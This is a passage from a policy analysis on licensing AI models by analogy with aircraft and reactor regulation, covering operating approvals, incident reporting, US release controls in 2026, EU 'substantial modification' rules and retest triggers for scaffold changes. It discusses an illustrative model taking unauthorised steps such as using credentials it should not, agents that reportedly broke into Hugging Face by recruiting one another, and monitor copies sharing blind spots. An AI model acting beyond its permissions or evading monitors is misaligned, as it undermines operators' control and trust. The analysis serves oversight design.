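Britain also approves a reactor's design and its operation separately, but only the operating approval is compulsory. Under generic design assessment (GDA), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design without reference to a site. According to the ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of new nuclear power stations*, two small reactor designs completed the process with no fundamental shortfalls, one in December 2025 and the other in March 2026.

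In the UK, a company can't install or operate a reactor without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* explains that the applicant has to show that its organisation can meet the licence's 36 conditions at a suitable site. The ONR can also set legally binding hold points, such as the start of safety-related construction, which the company can't pass without the ONR's agreement. Some companies now apply for a licence without a Generic Design Assessment, but they still have to meet the same safety standards before they build.

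### New US nuclear rules in 2026

The NRC is changing its rules quickly because a May 2025 executive order told it to speed up licensing. In March 2026 it finalised Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Like Part 52, Part 53 offers a range of licensing options. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that it allows for reactors that are built and fuelled in a factory, then shipped to where they will run.

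Two further packages are still proposals. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let manufacturers have their operating programmes approved along with the reactor, so that a later operator could adopt them. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed removing the expiry date from standard design approvals. Each change would move some work to the design stage, but the operator would still need its own licence.

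Two NRC changes from the autumn would also be useful for AI. A final rule lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify the differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). An AI developer that relied on an older model's tests could likewise be required to list the differences between the models that could affect safety. The NRC is also narrowing its independent safety committee's reviews to new kinds of reactor and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Few people are skilled at evaluating AI, so it may make sense to reserve them for models with new abilities, though somebody would have to decide what counts as new.

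### The same scheme for model M

| Aviation and nuclear power | AI equivalent | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate or reactor design certification | Tests of the model under a reference setup, with an elicitation margin | Capability |
| Airline's ETOPS approval or site licence | Permission to run the model with stated tools, budget and oversight | Deployed configuration |
| Reports of engine shutdowns | Reports of unauthorised steps, with the number of runs | Propensity |

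For the design certificate, the certifier would hire evaluators as strong as the specialists, and they would find that M can reach 20 hours, which is over the 16-hour line. If crossing the line triggers security duties rather than a ban, the certifier can approve M as a hosted model on condition that the developer guards the weights. The certificate would also list the scaffold versions, tools, token budgets and safeguards it covers, just as the FAA's approval of an aircraft lists what it covers.

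The hospital's server agent would need individual approval, but the law firm's document reader would not, just as a twin-engine aircraft that stays near airports needs no ETOPS approval. The closest equivalent to diversion time is how long the agent can run before a person can stop it. The hospital's engineers get alerts only on weekdays, so an agent that goes wrong at 5 p.m. on Friday may run for 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. If it runs 200 jobs over a weekend, M's rate of 1 in 2,000 gives about a 10% chance of an unauthorised step, or roughly five such weekends a year. An inspector could refuse approval until the hospital has someone on call, or approve the agent for weekdays only.

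In-service reports would then test the 1-in-2,000 figure. At 100,000 runs a month, customers would reach 250,000 runs in about two and a half months, with about 125 unauthorised steps if the figure is right. That would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 18% either way if the steps were independent, or about 55% if they came in groups of ten. A regulator could set stricter limits for agents that run longer without supervision, as the FAA does for longer diversions. M might pass a limit of 1 per 1,000 runs for supervised work and fail a limit of 1 per 10,000 for work over a weekend.

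The weak point is that operators may not notice the events. A crew can hardly miss an engine shutdown, but an agent can use a password it shouldn't have without anyone seeing. If operators notice only one in five of these steps, M appears to have a rate of 1 in 10,000. An operator that checks its logs carefully would also look worse than one that doesn't, so the regulator would need to audit a sample of logs.

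Hold points could be the most useful thing to borrow from nuclear power. A developer would need the regulator's agreement before first using a model internally, before selling access and before publishing the weights. The hold point before internal use matters most because the risk starts with that use, as a reactor's risk starts when the company loads fuel.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An aircraft regulator mostly wants proof that a design can do something, such as fly for three hours on one engine, and a flight test is good evidence that it can. A capability threshold requires evidence that a model can't do something, and repeated failed attempts don't prove that. Engineers can also calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel, weight and drag, and an airline can't double that range by changing the operating manual. People find out what a model can do by testing it, and a new scaffold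 may multiply its time horizon.

This objection applies mainly to design approval. Aviation also relies on trial where calculation can't settle a question, which is why the FAA asks for 250,000 engine-hours. Operating approval and in-service reporting don't require a theory of what a model could do if other people used it.

Because every copy of a model's weights is identical, and a simple computer check can confirm this, production certificates are almost unnecessary. But copying also makes theft much worse. Someone who steals an airliner has one aircraft and needs a runway, fuel and a crew, whereas someone who steals M can run as many copies as they have chips for, outside the limits of any operating approval. Enriched uranium is a closer comparison, because US law requires a licence even to possess it, but nobody can copy uranium. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce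 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Attackers also adapt. People will study an AI certificate for its gaps, whereas publishing the FAA's standards doesn't make engines fail more often. Last year's rate of successful attacks on M's safeguards may be a poor guide once someone publishes a new jailbreak. Nuclear power offers some precedent because the NRC considers security at each site, but the precedent is limited because a reactor's attackers have to reach the site.

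Two engines are also more likely to fail independently than two copies of a model. Suppose a second copy of M reviews the first one's actions and misses 1 unauthorised step in 20. If its misses are independent of the first copy's faults, the combined rate falls to 1 in 40,000. If both copies share a blind spot, the rate stays at 1 in 2,000. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were more likely to fail together than independent agents would be, because they recruited one another.

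FAA inspectors can get to know every airline, but AI has millions of operators. If a million businesses each needed a two-hour review once a year, the regulator would need about 1,000 full-time inspectors for the reviews alone. A more realistic system would exempt low-risk uses and require individual approval only for hospitals, power grids and the developers' own research agents. The companies that host models would have to enforce standard conditions on all other operators, though open-weight models have no host to do this.

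The timescales are very different too. The AP1000's certification runs for another 40 years, whereas M's certificate would last less than nine months under the illustrative margin for better elicitation. British regulators aim to assess a reactor design in two years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete.

### US control of AI releases since June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and security. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. It also told them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, under a voluntary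 framework, developers would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and restored them on 1 July. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to check each customer's nationality, in which case a condition on who could use the models became a ban because nobody could enforce it.

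The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that the U.S. order to suspend access might have resulted from a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5. If those flaws were the reason, the problem lay in only one of the two configurations the order covered.

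OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6. According to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), OpenAI began on 26 June with a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. In August it reportedly finished the framework but didn't publish it.

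Design approval for AI models therefore exists in a rough form. The government can test a model before release and delay it. But it tests mainly for hacking, not autonomy, and unlike an aircraft maker, a developer can't read the standard it has to meet. There is no federal equivalent of operating approval for the businesses that run these models. The limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 governed who could use a model, but the government imposed them on the developers, case by case. Utah's prescription pilot is closer to operating approval, since the state agreed to a particular use with reporting conditions. California's SB 53 requires some reporting on models in service.

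### Proposals for a licence, and their critics

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as, in practice, an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the withdrawal as an arbitrary, after-the-fact form of licensing. Conner worries mainly about abuse. He argues that without published rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's.

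Most of these critics think the government should have some power over releases. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has roughly the right structure and should be mandatory.

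A licence would need a published definition of which models it covers. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, calls this the order's hardest provision to carry out and describes frontier systems as probabilistic and increasingly autonomous. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review. That seems right, because publishing the benchmarks would help attackers and let developers train on them.

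Licensing AI models also faces a constitutional objection that has no counterpart in aviation. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. The objection applies most to open-weight release, where the licence would control publication. An operating approval for a hospital's server agent restricts what a machine does, so it should be easier to defend.

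These proposals mostly concern the developer. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's autonomy level, which comes closer to approval of operation. But the certificate would cover the agent and would not show that the business running it is competent.

The NRC's procedure has much of what the June arrangement lacked, including published criteria, a chance to ask for a hearing and a formal finding at the end. But it is slow, with notice periods longer than the time between some model releases. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from some procedural law to save time, but that would remove protections the critics want. A compromise could follow the NRC's power to allow interim operation during a hearing. A developer could offer a new model to a limited group, under close monitoring and for a fixed number of weeks, while the regulator finished its tests and heard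 objections. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 worked much like this, but without a fixed deadline or published reasons.

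## When a change calls for a new approval

A design certificate or operating approval covers a particular configuration, but an AI product's configuration rarely stays the same for long. In the month after a hospital gets permission to run M on its servers, the scaffold may update itself, an engineer may give the agent a new tool, and M's developer may retrain the model. A substantial modification is a change after approval that is large enough to make the approval no longer valid. Regulators have to decide in advance which changes count as substantial, because nobody could review every change.

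### Changes that can move a system over the line

Most changes come from the developer or the operator.

| Change | Example with M | What it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer puts a successor behind the same product name | Capability and propensity |
| Fine-tuning | A customer trains M on its own records | Skill at that work; sometimes willingness to obey harmful requests |
| Scaffold update | A new version keeps better notes on long jobs | The length of task M can finish |
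| Added tool or permission | The document reader gets a command line | What M can affect |
| Larger inference budget | The limit rises from 5 million to 50 million tokens per job | The length of task M can finish |
| Removed safeguard | The hospital turns off the block on deleting backups | The harm from a mistake |
| New users | The law firm opens its document reader to the public | Misuse, and situations that nobody tested |

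A system can also cross the threshold when nobody has changed it, as M would if a third party published a scaffold as good as the specialists'.

The systems around M can change too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate. A given score now means something slightly different, so the ward system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen to M if it took its instructions from another company's model.

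### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines substantial modification only for what it calls high-risk systems. These are mainly systems intended for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and safety components of regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed purposes, the provider does this assessment itself.

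Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider had assessed the system.

Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current user simply keeps using the system. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, CERRE explains, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

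Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release also don't count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and documented them. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment costs more but leaves more room for later changes.

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The same happens to a company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. In CERRE's example, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the chatbot. If the company's HR staff only use the chatbot to summarise and compare CVs, it is much less clear whether the company becomes a provider.

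These rules are a poor trigger for an autonomy threshold because they depend so heavily on purpose. Suppose the law firm gave M's document reader a command line and an email account. The system would become far more independent, but Article 25 wouldn't apply because a law firm's contract review isn't on the high-risk list. CERRE also notes that an agent may take up a high-risk task by itself as part of a broader job. Article 25 doesn't suit such cases, because nobody decided to use the agent for that task.

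The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

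In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommended that the guidelines give examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, and that they distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and human oversight.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like M, which have no single intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.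 If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

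A calculation shows how much the one-third rule leaves out. Suppose M took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so that a modifier becomes a provider above 10^25. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. If M has 500 billion parameters and someone fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, that takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 operations,

or about one part in 33,000 of the amount that would count. Fine-tuning on that scale could easily remove M's refusals.

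Adding a scaffold takes no training compute. The specialists who took M from 5 hours to 20 changed its scaffold, tools and inference budget, so under this rule they did not modify the model. The rules for AI systems cover scaffolds, but they require a new assessment only if the system is high-risk. An autonomous agent built on M for a purpose not listed as high-risk therefore needs no new assessment under either set of rules.

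In the Commission's defence, the one-third rule is meant to determine who has to take on a provider's duties. A company can apply it using its own records, and it spares thousands of small firms from documenting minor adjustments. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion now and describes it as forward-looking. But the rule doesn't identify which changes are dangerous, so a safety regulator would need a different test.

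*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes two ways to regulate smaller changes. Lawmakers could require companies that modify a model to test it for new dangerous capabilities and report risks, or require the original developer to build in safeguards and limit what others can modify. Limiting modifications is easier for a hosted model like M than for one with published weights.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

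Another approach is to compare how the model behaves before and after the change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their preferred method gives each model a level in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences to get a distance. If M scores 3, 3, 4 and 2 before a change and 3, 4, 4 and 3 after it, the distance is 2. The modified model counts as new when the distance passes a set limit.

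Adding up the differences prevents a company from hiding a large change in a series of small updates, as long as the updates don't reverse one another. In that case, the distances between successive versions sum to the distance between the first version and the last.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. This can miss an important gain. If the new model gives the same answers as the old one on every question up to a certain difficulty and then does far better on the next level, most answers still match.

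Neither method would be enough for an autonomy threshold. The sum of differences treats a loss of ability the same as a gain, but only a gain can move a model past the threshold. The study also leaves the limit to policymakers.

More importantly, Pacchiardi and colleagues classify scaffolds, tools and better prompts as techniques that don't modify the model, and they don't settle how far a regulator should consider them. A behavioural test of the bare model would therefore miss the specialists' work on M, just as the compute test does. The obvious fix is to compare whole systems, the old weights in the old scaffold against the new weights in the new scaffold.

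### How aviation, nuclear power and medicine handle changes

Under the US changed product rule, a manufacturer can usually amend an aircraft's existing type certificate when it changes the design. The change and the areas it affects generally have to meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies. Exceptions cover changes that the FAA doesn't consider significant, and cases where meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. The manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

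Boeing took this route with the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the most it could move the horizontal tail at a time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA staff who assessed the aircraft didn't know about the expansion, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

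MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An international team of aviation authorities later found that the approval process hadn't dealt adequately with cumulative effects or with the way systems and crews interact. The team recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft.

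The same mistake can happen with AI products. One team at M's developer may improve how the scaffold keeps notes while another raises the token limit and a third adds a tool. Each team can truthfully report a minor change, but nobody measures what M can do with all three changes.

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a US reactor operator can change its plant or procedures without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change doesn't alter the plant's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. For example, the operator needs approval if the change would more than minimally raise the frequency of an accident covered in the plant's safety analysis, or create the possibility of a type of accident the analysis doesn't cover. The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

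This rule is attractive for AI because it depends on the consequences of a change, not on its size. For M's server agent, the question would be whether a change makes possible a kind of harm that wasn't considered in the approval. Adding an email tool clearly does, though it may take only ten lines of code.

The weakness of 50.59 is that the operator judges its own change. Southern California Edison relied largely on this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. Critics argued that the new generators differed enough from the old ones that Edison should have sought the NRC's approval first.

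The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned changes to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits a plan along with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company whose software reads heart scans could retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided that each new version passes the agreed accuracy tests.

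Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to bound in advance how much fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. That is a serious problem for an exemption that relies on predicting the result. An FDA-style plan avoids this problem because the company tests each version against agreed limits before releasing it. Its weakness is that a test of what M can do gives only a lower bound on M's capabilities, whereas a scan reader's output can be checked directly against doctors' diagnoses.

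### Up to 18 scaffold releases a week

Scaffolds change much faster than aircraft or reactors. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding scaffolds between March 2025 and February 2026, with two conventional software projects for comparison.

| Project | Releases per week |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 |
| Codex | 12.4 |
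| Gemini CLI | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 |
| VS Code (conventional) | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI (conventional) | 0.6 |

If a regulator took three weeks to test one version of OpenCode, the project would release about 54 more before the test was finished. Users may not notice these changes, since some tools, such as Qwen Code, can install updates without prompting the user.

The headline release rates probably overstate the problem. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 43 of them seem to have been stable, or 1.5 a week. A regulator could reasonably ignore the other releases if customers don't use them.

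Ben Sghaier and colleagues also tested whether the updates made any difference by running 35 successive stable versions of Qwen Code, all with the same model, twice on each of 50 software bugs. The share of bugs fixed didn't improve significantly, although later versions used nearly twice as many tokens. Vaughan reports in *Don't Blame the LLM*, a blog post about the study, that the share ranged from 23% to 39%. With only 100 runs per version, chance alone could produce much of that spread.

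Most scaffold updates probably don't need approval, but a few matter, and ordinary checks don't find them. Every change to which Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced a drop in quality had passed all of the project's automated checks. Those checks test whether the code works, not how well the agent performs, so they would probably miss a jump in ability too.

The study gives some guidance on which updates to examine. Drops in quality were most often associated with changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that decides what the model sees. Changes to security features and extensions were mostly neutral. But the study measured how many bugs the agent fixed. A change that loosened the sandbox or let the agent install new tools might make the system much more dangerous without changing that score.

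Screening is far cheaper than approval. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 100 runs cost $1,000, so screening every OpenCode release would cost about $18,000 a week. Screening only the stable versions, at 1.5 a week, would cost $1,500. The company that publishes or hosts the scaffold can run the test once for all its customers. The tasks would have to be much longer than those in this study, though, because a skilled person could fix any of its 50 bugs within four hours, and M's line is at 16 hours.

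### A trigger list for M

The simplest way to reduce retests is to test M with the widest settings the operator might want. The hospital's agent uses up to 50 million tokens per job. If the certifier tests it at 200 million and it passes, the hospital can raise the limit to that level without a new approval. The same applies to tools, permissions and users. The certifier then records the tested range in the approval, and most changes within that range need no retest.

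| Change | Duty |
|---|---|
| Budget, tools and users stay within the tested range | Log it |
| Bug fix, or faster hardware that gives the same outputs | Log it |
| Stable scaffold release that passes the screening test | Include it in a monthly notice |
| Removal of a tool or permission | Notify within a week |
| Change in who monitors the agent, with the same hours and powers | Notify within a week |
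| Scaffold release that scores clearly higher, or changes what the model sees on long jobs | Retest the time horizon before use |
| Fine-tuning | Retest refusals and unauthorised steps, and screen for new abilities |
| New weights | Full test |
| New tool or permission outside the tested range | New review of the operating approval |
| Budget above the tested range | Extend the curve of score against budget |
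| Removed safeguard, or access for the general public | Retest against people trying to misuse the product |
| No change | Retest by the expiry date |

Removing a permission needs a notice because it can increase risk. If M takes unauthorised steps when something blocks its task, as in the earlier example, cancelling one of the agent's logins could make those steps more common.

No list will cover every change, so the rule also needs a question like the one in 50.59. If a change could make possible a kind of harm that the approval didn't consider, the company has to retest even if the change isn't on the list. The company makes this judgment first and records its reasons, and the regulator audits a sample. If the regulator finds that a company wrongly skipped a retest, the approval should lapse from the day of the change, so that the company gains nothing by guessing in its own favour.

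Whoever makes the change should have the duty, as in Article 25. M's developer would be responsible for new weights and the hospital for new permissions. They also need to tell each other about their changes. CERRE notes that the AI Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to inform the original provider, so the developer might not learn that the hospital had removed a safeguard.

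The duty should start when the new version is first used for real work, including within the company that developed it. Otherwise a company could give a tenth of its users an untested version and call it an experiment. CERRE describes this kind of trial as common practice and finds it unclear whether the AI Act treats it as testing or deployment.

### Setting the expiry date

An expiry date deals with changes in the world that no company makes. It can follow from how close the model is to a limit. Suppose the security conditions on M's design certificate are strong enough for a model with a time horizon of up to 30 hours, and the specialists have measured M at 20. If better techniques double the horizon of an unchanged model every year, as in the earlier illustration, the certificate should last

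12 × log₂(30/20) ≈ 7 months.

A model measured at 10 hours would get 19 months, and one measured at 28 hours about five weeks. Neither figure includes a margin for test error.

Changes to the product can use up the same allowance. If an approved scaffold update raises M's horizon by 10%, to 22 hours, the expiry date moves from 7 months after the original test to about 5.4 months. The developer can still make the improvement but must return for a full test sooner.

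Techniques don't improve smoothly, so a sudden advance should also end the certificate early. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and research papers, and reassess deployed models when a new technique appears. For M, the rule could require a retest within 30 days of anyone publishing a scaffold that raises a similar model's horizon by half. The developer should run the retest, since its only cost would be the computation. The regulator should decide which publications count, because a developer might overlook those that would require a retest.

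### Cost and salami slicing

The main objection to a list like this is that it discourages improvement. If an update triggers expensive tests, a company may leave a known fault in place. CERRE warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that providers stop updating their systems. The warning is reasonable, but companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, gave support or input to the series in which it appeared.

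The list keeps the cost of retesting down. Most changes fall inside the tested range, and a retest covers only what the change affects, so a hospital that adds an email tool doesn't have to pay to measure M's time horizon again. Urgent security fixes should be released first and tested afterwards, because attackers could exploit the flaw while a fix is being tested. Most of the remaining cost falls on developers when they release new weights, and many already run extensive tests then.

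The opposite worry is salami slicing, in which a company divides a large change into pieces too small to trigger a new approval. This can happen by accident when a team ships small updates every week.

Guidance on 50.59 guards against this. A change counts as minimal if it raises the calculated radiation dose from an accident by no more than 10% of the gap between the current dose and the limit. The gap shrinks with every change, so even a long series never reaches the limit. The rule works only when engineers can calculate the effect precisely. If M's projected horizon were 13.8 hours and the line 16 hours, the first change could add at most 0.22 hours under the same rule, and no test of an AI agent can detect a difference that small.

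Measurement error makes slicing easier for AI products. With 100 runs per version and a success rate around 30%, two versions must differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to stand out from chance. A company could make twelve updates that each add 2 points, and every comparison with the previous version would look like noise, but comparing the last version with the one the certifier fully tested would show a gain of 24 points. The screening test should therefore always use the last fully tested version as its baseline.

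CERRE suggests a similar backstop for the EU, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but cautions that this would add to the compliance burden. An expiry date adds this check to M's rule, because the certifier tests the whole system again however small the changes were. A company could still save its largest improvements for just after each test. The screening would catch a sudden jump, but several modest improvements could go unnoticed for months, which is a good reason to keep the interval between tests short for any model near its limit.
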